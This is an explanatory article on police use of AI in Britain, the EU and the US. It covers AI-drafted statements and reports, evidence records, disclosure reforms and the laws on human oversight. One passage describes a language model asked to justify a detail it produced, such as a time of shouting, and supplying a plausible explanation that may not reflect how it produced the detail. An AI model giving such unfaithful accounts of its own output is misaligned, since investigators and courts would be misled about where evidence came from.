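Logs that officers write unaided have faults too, as the late records in the West Midlands show. An SIO who dictates reasons in the car and lets approved software transcribe and tidy them would probably keep a better log than one who writes it up a week later. An SIO could also use software to test a decision by recording it with the reasons, asking the tool for objections, and logging the objections and the reply. In both cases the SIO supplies the reasons before the software processes them.

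### Evidence in rape cases

Derbyshire Constabulary is separately conducting a criminal investigation into an officer's alleged use of AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. HuffPost Greece reports that this officer is not the detective the IOPC is investigating. The alleged offence is perverting the course of justice, according to the force's statement in Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The force removed the officer from frontline duties and had made no arrests by mid-June 2026. It has not said what the officer allegedly did in any particular case.

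Irish Legal News' *England* reports claims by unnamed sources that the officer, a detective, used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to maximise the impact of the statements and to produce material likely to support a charge. One source said he had used "good-sounding words" to reach outcomes he thought were justified. The Crown Prosecution Service is reviewing a number of rape convictions but hasn't disclosed how many. It is in contact with defence lawyers and the courts. That month the head of PoliceAI said several forces had been told to stop using AI to draft court statements.

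If the allegations are true, the harm would be more serious than clumsy or inaccurate wording. A victim impact statement is supposed to be the victim's own account of what the crime did to her. Software that makes it more powerful may add fear or injury she never described, and a defence lawyer could then use those additions to question her honesty about the rape itself. Prosecutors use case summaries to help decide whether the evidence justifies a charge, so a summary written to obtain a charge weakens one of the main checks on the police.

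A conviction under review may still be safe. The jury may have convicted on DNA, messages and the victim's testimony in court, and never have seen anything a chatbot wrote. To find out, reviewers need to compare the documents with what the victim originally said, which is fairly easy if police kept a recording or an officer's notes of the conversation. If only the AI version is left, somebody may have to ask her again, perhaps years later, about something she hoped was over.

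Openly approved tools can also get a victim's account wrong. Hertfordshire Constabulary piloted an application that turns the audio of video interviews with domestic abuse victims into summary documents, including formal witness statements. Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird evaluated its first version. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the AI-generated statements were less readable than the average officer-written one, and that the researchers found hallucinations.

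Poor readability makes a hallucination more dangerous, because a witness has to read her statement and sign it as true. If the language is stiff and unlike her own, she may not notice that a sentence is wrong, or may assume the police phrase things that way. Having an officer read the statement aloud to her, with the recording available, would catch some of these errors but use up some of the time the software saved.

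The University of Portsmouth blog *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such errors compound as information passes through several AI stages. It also warns that problems with AI-generated interviews may emerge only in court, long after the interview.

### Axon's Draft One

The United States has longer experience with AI-written reports, mainly because of Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model built with OpenAI's technology turns the transcript into a narrative report with marked gaps for details the officer has to supply. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, fill the gaps, add anything the microphone missed, and sign the report as his or her own.

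The software works only from sound, so if an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the transcript contains the shout but not the man's stillness. The officer can correct the draft but may have little reason to. Officers who know how the software works may also begin to describe aloud what they see. That would make the drafts more complete, but the official account would then be based on a running commentary that may be mistaken or made with the report in mind.

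The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* warns that an inaccurate or incomplete report could lead to charges against an innocent person while the real criminal goes unnoticed. San Francisco restricted its pilot to citations and lower-level cases, which limits the harm a single bad report can do. But lawyers are probably least likely to watch the footage in those cases, so errors in them may also go uncorrected the longest.

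Axon markets Draft One mainly as a way to save time, with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said it had cut report-writing time by 82%. At that rate, a 50-minute report would take nine minutes, including reading the draft, filling the gaps and checking it. An officer who finished in nine minutes could not have replayed all of a 20-minute incident at normal speed. A saving that large would raise the question of how much checking officers were doing.

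Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the Fort Collins figure rested on officers' own estimates. The figures for another system in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) were also self-reported. Officers said that system saved them 21.93 minutes a report, or 41.81% of the usual time, and rated its drafts 4.46 out of 5 on average. These self-reports are good evidence that officers liked the software but weaker evidence that it saved time, because typing a report may feel longer than correcting one even when it isn't.

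*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found no meaningful time saving. Random assignment matters because officers who volunteer for new software may already be faster or keener than their colleagues. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. Adams, a former police officer, had expected the software to save time, though he doubted the 82% figure.

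The preprint *No Man's Hand* (2024) notes that nobody had previously reported an experimental test of the vendors' claims. The trial took place in one medium-sized department, so its result may not hold for every force, and Axon has had time to improve the product since. With 85 officers, the trial could also have missed a small time saving. But it is much better evidence than a testimonial, and its result fits later decisions by two departments. Manchester and Anchorage both stopped using Draft One in 2024, and Anchorage cited zero time savings, according to Techdirt.

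Better reports could still justify the software. The ACLU describes a later study, co-written by Adams, in which reviewers read 80 police reports, including 20 that officers had drafted with Draft One. The AI-assisted reports had longer words and a higher reading grade, and were harder to read. Adams calls this "better" only in a narrow sense. The result matches the Hertfordshire finding, although the two studies tested different products and kinds of document.

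The reviewers also tried to identify the AI-assisted reports and did no better than chance. Supervisors and prosecutors probably can't identify them either, so they can't give such reports extra scrutiny unless the reports are marked as AI-assisted. Reviewers rated accuracy too, but these ratings mean little unless the reviewer can compare the report with the footage, because a fluent report of something that never happened could score well.

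A police department could preserve more of what an officer remembers by having the officer write a few sentences before seeing the AI draft. The constable in the dead man's house could then record the whisky and the loose carpet, and a supervisor could compare her note with the draft. This would add perhaps three minutes to each report, and the Manchester trial gives little reason to expect the software to save enough time to offset this.

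## Keeping, disclosing and testing AI-assisted evidence

The constable's note about the whisky and the loose carpet can help a court only if police keep it and the defence learns that it exists. The same applies to whatever went into the AI draft. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or software did to it. A lawyer can learn much of this about a handwritten statement by questioning the officer who wrote it, but an officer who used software may not know where a sentence came from.

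### The records a defence lawyer needs

A defence lawyer may ask whether police used AI, what they gave it, what it produced and what anyone later added or removed. Police Professional adds the harder questions of whether anyone checked every claim against the original evidence and whether there is a complete record of the exchange with the software.

To answer all of these, a force needs six records: the source material, such as the interview recording; the version of the system that processed it; the prompts, or instructions, the officer typed; the raw output; the human edits; and some proof of checking. The version is easy to overlook, but vendors update their products often, so the tool a defence expert tests before trial may not be the one police used a year earlier.

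The force has to save these records at the time because an expert who runs the same prompt later can't expect to get the same draft. Language models usually pick each next word at random from several likely ones.

Asking a model to explain its answer does not reliably show how it produced that answer. Suppose the draft of a neighbour's statement puts shouting at ten o'clock, and the detective later asks the model why. The model has the question and perhaps the earlier conversation, but no record of the calculation that produced "ten o'clock". It generates a plausible answer, for instance that the neighbour mentioned the time. This may be true, but the detective can check it only by playing the recording, which makes the explanation unnecessary. If the vendor has replaced the model in the meantime, the explanation comes from a different model than the one that wrote the draft.

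Some products also display reasoning that the model generated before it answered. Police should keep this text because it dates from the time of the analysis, but it is still model output and may omit factors that influenced the result. An audit trail comes from separate software that logs each input, output and edit as it happens.

### From an interview to a witness statement

Suppose a detective records a 40-minute interview with the neighbour in the staircase case. She says she heard a man shouting, that she didn't see the dead man's brother leave, and that the dead man had been unsteady on his feet for weeks. An AI tool transcribes the interview and drafts a statement, which the detective tidies and the neighbour signs. It reads: "At about 10 p.m. I heard his brother shouting. I saw his brother leave." The statement doesn't mention the dead man's unsteadiness.

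The statement has four errors, and each has a different cause.

| Record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Interview recording | The neighbour said she "didn't see" the brother leave, but the transcript has "did see". |
| Prompt | The detective asked for a statement "about the argument", so the software left out the unsteadiness. |
| Raw output | The software's first draft already contained "at about 10 p.m.", a time she never gave. |
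| Human edits | The draft had "a man shouting", and the detective changed it to "his brother shouting". |
| System version | The tool was a version that the vendor later found to drop short words when two people talk at once. |
| Proof of checking | The detective approved the statement after two minutes and never played the recording. |

Comparing the statement with the recording would reveal all four errors, so a force that could keep only one record should keep the recording. The other five records help explain how the errors got there, which affects what police should do next. The transcription fault could have reversed the meaning of statements in other cases, and the force can use the version record to find which ones to reread. If the detective gave the same prompt for every witness, other evidence of an accident may be missing too. The change from "a man" to "his brother" is the most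 serious error. The neighbour may have recognised the voice and told the detective so on the doorstep, or the detective may have written in his own theory. The detective has to answer for that edit in person, and without the raw output he could blame the software.

A record that a detective checked an AI output doesn't prove that the check was thorough. A log can show that the detective never played the recording, but not whether a detective who played it was listening. Police Professional distinguishes checking an output against the underlying evidence from reading it and deciding that it looks reasonable. A box marked "reviewed" on a form doesn't show which of these the detective did.

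With all six records, an AI-assisted statement could be easier to test than a traditional one. An officer can take down a witness's account by hand without recording her, and if she later disputes the wording, the court has only her word against the officer's. Software that drafts a statement from speech has to record the speech, at least briefly, so the force only has to keep the recording.

### The pause on court statements

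Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, said in early June 2026 that he had intervened to stop some forces using AI in criminal justice work, the Financial Times reported. According to AI Directory, the forces were using commercially available tools, which nobody had properly assessed, to help turn interviews into court statements. Murray also warned forces against using AI to prepare disclosure schedules, the lists on which police reveal the material they hold.

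It is unclear how many forces were involved. The reports refer to "several" that used the tools and "some" that Murray told to pause, but don't name them. Not every force used the tools; Cleveland Police (2026), for example, told a member of the public in February that it does not use AI to transcribe witness statements.

According to *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, Murray accepted the use of AI to search hours of street-camera footage for a suspect or to find child abuse images, which also spares officers from viewing them. He was most concerned about AI that presents the evidence to the defence. This distinction makes sense because a court can watch a clip that software found, but someone reading a statement or a schedule entry has to rely on its description of something they haven't seen.

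Murray also said that technology in the criminal justice system must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. Juries apply that standard to a whole case, and it is hard to turn into a test for software. Suppose a statement contains 40 facts and a tool has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The whole statement would have a 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, chance of being correct, so about a third of statements would contain an error. For 95% of statements to be free of errors, the tool would have to get about 99.87% of facts right. Whoever decides when to lift the pause will need to set a required accuracy rate like this, and will also have to decide which errors matter, since a misspelt street name is less serious than a missing "not".

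The intervention seems to have been closer to strong advice than to the order described in headlines. Chief officers still decide how their forces use AI, and PoliceAI had not launched when the first reports appeared. The law reform organisation Justice had already called for an independent body to set national standards in *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* (2025), because 43 forces were experimenting without them. A chief constable could probably have ignored Murray, but would have struggled to explain it if a case later collapsed, so the advice may have worked about as well as an order.

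In late August, Police Professional still described the pause as ongoing. By then Murray had also endorsed a government plan to use AI in disclosure.

### AI in British disclosure

On 14 July the government accepted the main recommendations of Fisher's review and announced that it would legislate to let police use AI to review evidence. Officers currently process every potentially relevant file by hand and write a summary of each, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. The guidance behind this system dates from 1996, when the material for a case often fitted in one box. An average fraud case now contains more than four million documents.

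At a minute per document, one person would need about 38 years to look through them, so nobody does. Without AI, an officer would realistically run some keyword searches, open a fraction of the results and write thousands of short descriptions while tired. Such descriptions can be close to useless. A defence lawyer can't tell what to ask for from an entry that reads "phone download", but might be able to from a decent AI summary of the same phone.

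PoliceAI's 2026–27 pilots of summary tools are part of this plan. Murray's July position was consistent with his June warning if the pilots test the tools properly before officers rely on them. He objected to forces using commercial products that nobody had assessed, and PoliceAI is supposed to assess them. According to the Home Office, the policing minister argued at PoliceAI's launch that it would be pointless for each force to check products separately because most rely on the same few underlying models.

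A single national check would save effort, but a tool's accuracy also depends on what a force puts into it, including local accents, slang and audio from poor microphones. A model that passed the national check could still perform badly in Cleveland, and a flaw the check missed would affect every force at once.

Schedules may need more caution than statements. Suppose the dead man left his sister a voicemail saying that he had been dizzy again, and the software describes a batch of 50 voicemails as "family and work matters". The prosecutor reads the description and sees no reason to listen. The defence lawyer, whose client is the brother, doesn't ask for the batch. The neighbour had a chance to correct her statement before signing it, but the people who know what is in the voicemails may never read the schedule. Somebody could measure this risk during the pilots with fairly little work, by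 opening a random sample of the items that the software described as unimportant and publishing how often the description was misleading.

The Home Office has instead emphasised saving time. It expects PoliceAI to free six million hours of police time a year by 2028. It also cites an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022–23 on disclosure and case files for cases that prosecutors then decided not to pursue. That equals less than a tenth of the expected annual saving.

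The government also accepted a proposal for a national forum to oversee disclosure technology, with experts from policing, the judiciary, prosecutors and government. The list does not include defence lawyers, who are the most likely to notice a bad disclosure schedule. The legislation may take some time because the Starmer government, which announced it, has since left office.

Police can already reasonably record how they used AI tools in the Investigation Management Document, the form on which officers explain their enquiries to prosecutors. NPCC's *Introducing the New and Improved 2025 Investigation Management Document* (2025) announced that the form had been cut from 11 pages to three. Officers must complete it before charge in most Crown Court cases and all cases of rape and serious sexual offences. Some contested magistrates' court cases also need one, such as those that involve large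 amounts of digital material or in which police have set search parameters. An AI prompt is effectively a search parameter, so a senior investigating officer could attach the prompts and a list of the material searched. Once prosecutors have the form, officers add anything new on a separate sheet, so the original stays unchanged.

### California's law on AI-written reports

California has gone further than Britain by requiring some of these records by statute. SB 524 became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), and has applied since January 2026. An AI-assisted police report must carry a prominent notice that AI wrote it in full or in part, and must name every AI program involved. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

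California's Penal Code section 13663 also requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. EFF, an American digital-rights group that supported the bill, expects this to let judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote and which came from the software. EFF has accused vendors of designing report-writing tools to obscure the difference. Agencies must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used for the report.

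In the example of the neighbour's statement, rules like these would keep the invented time on record and let a lawyer find the detective's edit by comparing the first draft with the signed version. The detective would not have to keep the prompt that left out the unsteadiness, and the agency would have to name the program but not its version. The signature would be the only proof of checking.

An earlier version of the bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required agencies to keep every draft. This would have helped when an officer asks the software for more than one draft, because a lawyer who has only the first draft and the final report can't tell whether a new sentence came from the officer or from a later AI draft.

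The law defines AI more narrowly than its notice suggests. The definition covers software that drafts reports from body-worn or in-car camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. A general chatbot may well fall outside it, even when an officer types in notes and pastes the answer into a report, and so would most software that searches phones. The first draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. That seems fair, since the officer hasn't yet agreed to it, but it probably makes the draft less useful to a lawyer trying to show that the officer changed his story.

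### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American federal courts have considered a different problem, AI output that a party presents at trial as a finding. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge admits an expert's opinion only if it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule doesn't clearly apply if the opinion comes from software and the witness is a technician who "pressed the button" without knowing how the software works. The quoted phrase is from *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules.

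The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts, but the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

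In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would get notice before trial.

Opposing lawyers cannot cross-examine software as they can a human expert. The draft note advises judges to ask whether the system's training data represents the people involved, and whether anyone has tested the system in conditions similar to the case. Judges should also look at what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether outside researchers and the opposing party have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result, unless studies show a low error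 rate. The note also recommends warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

The committee did not send the new draft out for comment because it wanted to hear from technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October and struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 is therefore still only a proposal and may be abandoned.

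Losing the rule would affect police investigations less than the attention it has received suggests. The rule would cover a face match that prosecutors present to a jury, but the cases against Robert Williams and Angela Lipps never reached trial. It would not cover an AI-drafted witness statement, which contains no expert opinion, or a phone search that leads detectives to a genuine message, since the message itself is the evidence. A disclosure rule would cover more of this work. Ontario's civil rules committee has proposed one, for civil cases only, that requires parties to disclose the AI system, how its makers trained it, and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

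### Cybercheck

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company founded by Adam Mosher, makes Cybercheck. American police and prosecutors have used Cybercheck reports in murder cases as evidence that a suspect was near the scene.

In Akron, Ohio, lawyers for two men accused of murder in a robbery asked in April 2024 for the software's code and algorithm. They also accused Mosher of lying under oath about his expertise and making false claims about where and when others had used the technology. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Mosher did not answer a detailed list of questions about the motion. A company executive declined to comment because of ongoing court proceedings. One of the lawyers called it shocking that prosecutors still relied on Mosher as an expert.

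New York state police cited Cybercheck in a 2023 criminal complaint that linked a longtime suspect to the 2003 murder of Megan McDonald. Gomez (2024), in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*, reported on messages between a state police investigator and Cybercheck's founder which showed that both knew the county's prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. By June 2024, it was doubtful whether a court would ever hear the evidence.

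Rule 707 would probably have made little difference in Akron, even if Ohio's courts had adopted it, because the prosecutors had an expert, Mosher. His testimony would have had to pass the ordinary test for experts. An expert who helped create a secret system can describe how it is supposed to work, but the defence can't check his description against anything.

The code alone wouldn't have been enough either. To test a claim that a man was near a shop at a certain hour, the defence needs the data behind it. In the McDonald case, the obvious question is what data from 2003 the software could have used. A lawyer who had the data could compare it with phone records or an alibi, and might never need the algorithm. The code would matter more if the data looked sound but the conclusion didn't follow from it.

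If a vendor offered the SIO in the staircase case a report that placed the brother at the house, the SIO could ask for the underlying data before arresting the brother. A vendor that won't show its data to the police is unlikely to show it to the defence, so the SIO would have to find other evidence anyway.

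## What the law requires of the human overseer

Good records can show that a detective approved an AI output in ninety seconds, but whether that was long enough is a legal question. Several laws give people extra protections when a machine alone makes a decision about them, such as a right to learn of the decision or to have a person review it. Police avoid most of the duties that come with these protections if they can point to a human decision-maker, so the law has to distinguish an officer who made a decision from one who only clicked a button.

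Suppose the SIO in the staircase case now favours the burglar theory. Software ranks 20 people by how likely each is to have been in the house, using criminal records, phone-mast data and a neighbour's description of a man she saw. A detective spends ninety seconds reading the list, four and a half seconds per name, and approves it. The next morning officers arrest the man at the top of the list.

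### When a decision counts as automated

Police in the EU come under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, a data protection law separate from the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The prohibition covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody. National law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

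If "solely" is read literally, Article 11 does not cover the arrest, because a detective approved the list. A force could then avoid the rule by having someone approve each list without reviewing it.

The EU Court of Justice made that reading harder to defend in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

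The SCHUFA ruling interpreted the GDPR, so it doesn't settle what Article 11 means for police. But the two laws use similar words, and the arrested man's lawyer would surely cite the ruling and ask how often the force's officers changed a list. An agreement rate as high as the 95% for Spain's VioGén scores would suggest, but not prove, that the officers drew strongly on the ranking. The police could reply that the court was partly worried about a borrower dealing with two organisations, neither of which had to explain the score. That problem doesn't arise when the same force runs the software and makes the arrest, so a court would have less reason to interpret "solely" broadly.

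Britain has kept the word "solely" but now defines it. Under section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which Parliament added in 2025, a police decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The test has been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and matters for decisions that have an adverse legal effect or a similarly serious one. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

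Section 50A sets no minimum review time and doesn't list what the officer has to look at. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations describing cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, concludes that human review must be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". It covers the general UK rules rather than the police ones, but a court might well expect something similar from police.

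The ninety-second approval would probably fail the British test if officers arrested the man only because he was at the top of the list. The arrest has an adverse legal effect, and the ranking is profiling. The detective had time to read the names and scores, but not to open the phone records behind them. But the test applies to the decision to arrest, so it matters what else police did before morning. If a colleague spent an hour on the man's phone records and found independent reasons to suspect him, that work could count as meaningful involvement even though the approval was careless.

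Failing the test has milder consequences than it once did. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, the data protection regulator's guidance on the earlier police rule, describes a ban on significant automated decisions unless the law required or authorised them. Police may now make such decisions if they inform the person and let them challenge the decision and have a human intervene. Police still may not use sensitive data, including the biometric data in a face search, for these decisions unless the person explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises the decision.

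Police may also withhold these safeguards where applying them would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The force could therefore arrest the man because of the ranking and have somebody examine it properly while he was in custody, without necessarily breaching this part of data protection law. Arrest law is stricter because a constable who arrests without a warrant needs reasonable grounds to suspect the man, and a place on a list is a weak ground.

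Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, a law firm's advice on the new rules, recommends keeping auditable records of human decisions and later reviews. It also advises organisations to watch for guidance and case law on what "reasonably practicable" means. An SIO could keep these records in the decision log, noting who reviewed the ranking, what they opened and why they agreed with it.

### Which police systems the EU AI Act covers

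The main duties in the EU AI Act depend on what the vendor intends the software to do, not on who makes the final decision. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, state that human involvement does not change a system's classification, so a vendor can't make a suspect-ranking tool low-risk by adding an approval button.

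The table combines the Act's categories with the Commission's draft interpretation of them. The EU courts may eventually read the categories differently.

| Police system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of potential suspects | Yes | It profiles individuals |
| Face search in recorded footage | Yes | It identifies people remotely by biometric data |
| Check for faked video evidence | Yes | It evaluates the reliability of evidence |
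| Estimate of a woman's risk of further domestic violence | Yes | It assesses her risk of becoming a victim |
| Search, transcription or translation of seized material | No | It doesn't evaluate the reliability of evidence |
| Detection of burglaries that may share an offender | No | It compares incidents without profiling a particular person |
| Number-plate reader looking for a specific vehicle | No | It identifies vehicles, not people |

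A vendor whose product falls into a high-risk category can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the product performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. The vendor makes this judgment itself but must document its reasoning and register the system.

Vendors of evidence triage tools might claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, for which the Act gives indexing and searching as examples. But the Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly. It doesn't count scoring material or labelling it "useful" or "less useful" as a narrow procedural task, and it excludes specific recommendations about a case from preparatory work. Systems that profile people can't qualify for any of the exemptions, so the vendor of the ranked suspect list couldn't use them.

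The vendor of an ordinary phone search tool may not need an exemption, because the Commission's draft puts search, including search by meaning, outside the high-risk law enforcement category. The vendor would then have none of the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems. This is probably the weakest part of the Commission's approach, since a search tool that misses relevant messages can influence a murder investigation as much as a list of suspects can.

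Adding features could change that, because the Commission assesses linked components together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. It applies the same principle to AI agents. If a company sold European police a product that searched evidence and then proposed suspects, as Closure's product can, it would struggle to argue that the search was a separate, harmless part.

### What Article 14 requires

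Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
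- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The detective in the ninety-second case might have been able to do all of this without doing any of it. Article 14 concerns what the vendor makes possible, so the vendor could comply fully even if she hurried through the list.

The police force has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also take measures to ensure that officers follow the vendor's instructions for use, which must describe how people should oversee the system. If the instructions require officers to open the evidence behind each name, a force that routinely allows ninety-second approvals would probably be in breach. If they require only "human review", the force has a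 better defence. Vendors know that police prefer quick tools, so they have a commercial reason to write undemanding instructions.

The instructions must also state the accuracy the force can expect and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. The detective would at least know how often the ranking was wrong in tests. The force must keep the system's automatic logs, to the extent it controls them, for at least six months. A murder case can easily take longer than that to reach trial, so the SIO should arrange to keep the logs until the case is over.

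These duties don't apply yet. The amendments that delayed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For police systems in the listed categories, the classification rules, Article 14 and the duties of the forces using them now start on 2 December 2027.

The Act's prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, include a ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The list in the staircase case probably falls outside the ban because it draws on phone-mast data from the night of the death and concerns a crime that has already happened. The ban would probably cover a tool that used only personality and past behaviour to rank residents by their chance of committing the next burglary.

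### Confirming and authorising face searches

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement is exempt only where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

A second check is much more useful if it is independent of the first. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly confirm a quarter of innocent lookalikes. If their errors were unrelated, both would confirm about 6% of the lookalikes, compared with 25% if the second officer always agreed with the first. Even with careful officers, the real figure would probably fall between the two, because the same strong resemblance can fool both. The rule's word "separately" could rule out a check like the supervisor's four-minute approval in Robert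 Williams's case, but courts would have to decide how separate the officers must be.

Article 26(10) limits face searches in recorded footage. During an investigation, police need authorisation to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. The authorisation must come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. Police can request it before the search, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

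Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. If the street camera shows an unknown man leaving the house, the SIO could probably search for his face without it. If the SIO later suspects the brother and wants to search a month of town-centre footage for him, that search would need authorisation. The searches that led to the arrests of Williams and Angela Lipps were attempts to identify an unknown person, so similar searches in Europe would generally need no authorisation.

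Other limits apply even when police don't need authorisation. They must document each use in the case file and may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They also may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the search result. That last rule would forbid an arrest on the face match alone, but it's less demanding than Detroit's rule on independent evidence. A European force could argue that the match was no longer the sole basis for the arrest once a neighbour had picked out the same lookalike.

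### Federal policy in the United States

US federal policy uses a different threshold. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and lets their chief AI officers waive requirements in some circumstances.

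If a federal agent approved the suspect list in ninety seconds and arrested the man at the top, the ranking would almost certainly be a principal basis for the arrest. The agency would then have to apply the safeguards even though a person had approved the list. The memorandum lets the agency decide how thorough a suitable review is. It also doesn't bind state and local police, who make most American arrests. A city detective who did the same would be bound by state law, department policy and the constitutional requirement of probable cause.

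### Whether the duties are workable

Critics argue that people are bad at the kind of supervision these duties require. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* points out that people trust accurate systems more and are then less likely to notice failures, so better systems become harder to supervise. It concludes that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. Article 14 does mention automation bias, but it only requires vendors to enable overseers to stay aware of it. In the face-matching experiments, people still followed the labels even when warned to ignore them.

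It is also unclear how a court could tell whether the detective had "remained aware" of automation bias during those ninety seconds. She could say she had, and offer a training certificate as support. The British test has a similar weakness, because an officer can't know in advance whether ten minutes would count as meaningful involvement, and a force under pressure will be tempted to do the least that seems defensible.

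Criminal law already depends on vague standards, such as reasonable suspicion, which courts make more precise case by case. Exact rules can also be easier to evade. If the law required officers to spend five minutes on each software-ranked list, some would open the list and wait without reading it. But courts can refine a standard only if cases reach them, and a man whom police release after a day may never learn that software ranked him.

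The Commission's draft suggests a usable standard. Under the draft, where software compares a finished human assessment with past decisions, any later human review should cover the elements of the original assessment as well as the software's result. A similar standard for the suspect list would have the detective look at the evidence behind a name as well as the name. She could record a fact that supports suspecting the man and doesn't come from the ranking, and the best reason to think he is innocent.

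If this took ten minutes per person, reviewing all 20 would take more than three hours, and few forces would do it. But police arrested only one of them, so a duty to review in full only the people police are about to act against would have required ten minutes of review. That would be a workable way to protect the man at the top of the list, but it wouldn't help the SIO notice that the right man was in nineteenth place or missing from the list.

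## Who is held responsible when an AI-assisted investigation goes wrong

Suppose the man at the top of the suspect list was innocent and spent a night in a cell. He could blame the detective who approved the list in ninety seconds, the supervisor who agreed to the arrest, the force that bought and configured the software, or the vendor that made it. If he had been charged, he could also blame the prosecutor. CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), written for British forces, similarly divides accountability by role, from chief officers to the people who use the tools.

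In England and Wales he would normally sue the chief constable, who is liable under the Police Act 1996 for officers' unlawful conduct on duty. The police would have to justify the arrest, and he wouldn't have to prove that anyone had misused the software. The court could award him damages but couldn't discipline the detective or her supervisor. That is up to the force and, in serious cases, the IOPC, the police watchdog.

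### The watchdog's warning

On 13 October 2026 the IOPC warned that officers could commit misconduct with AI without knowing it. Its director general, Rachel Watson, described officers who believe they are doing the right thing, perhaps by speeding up a process, but end up under investigation because they don't know what their force allows. These officers could face dismissal.

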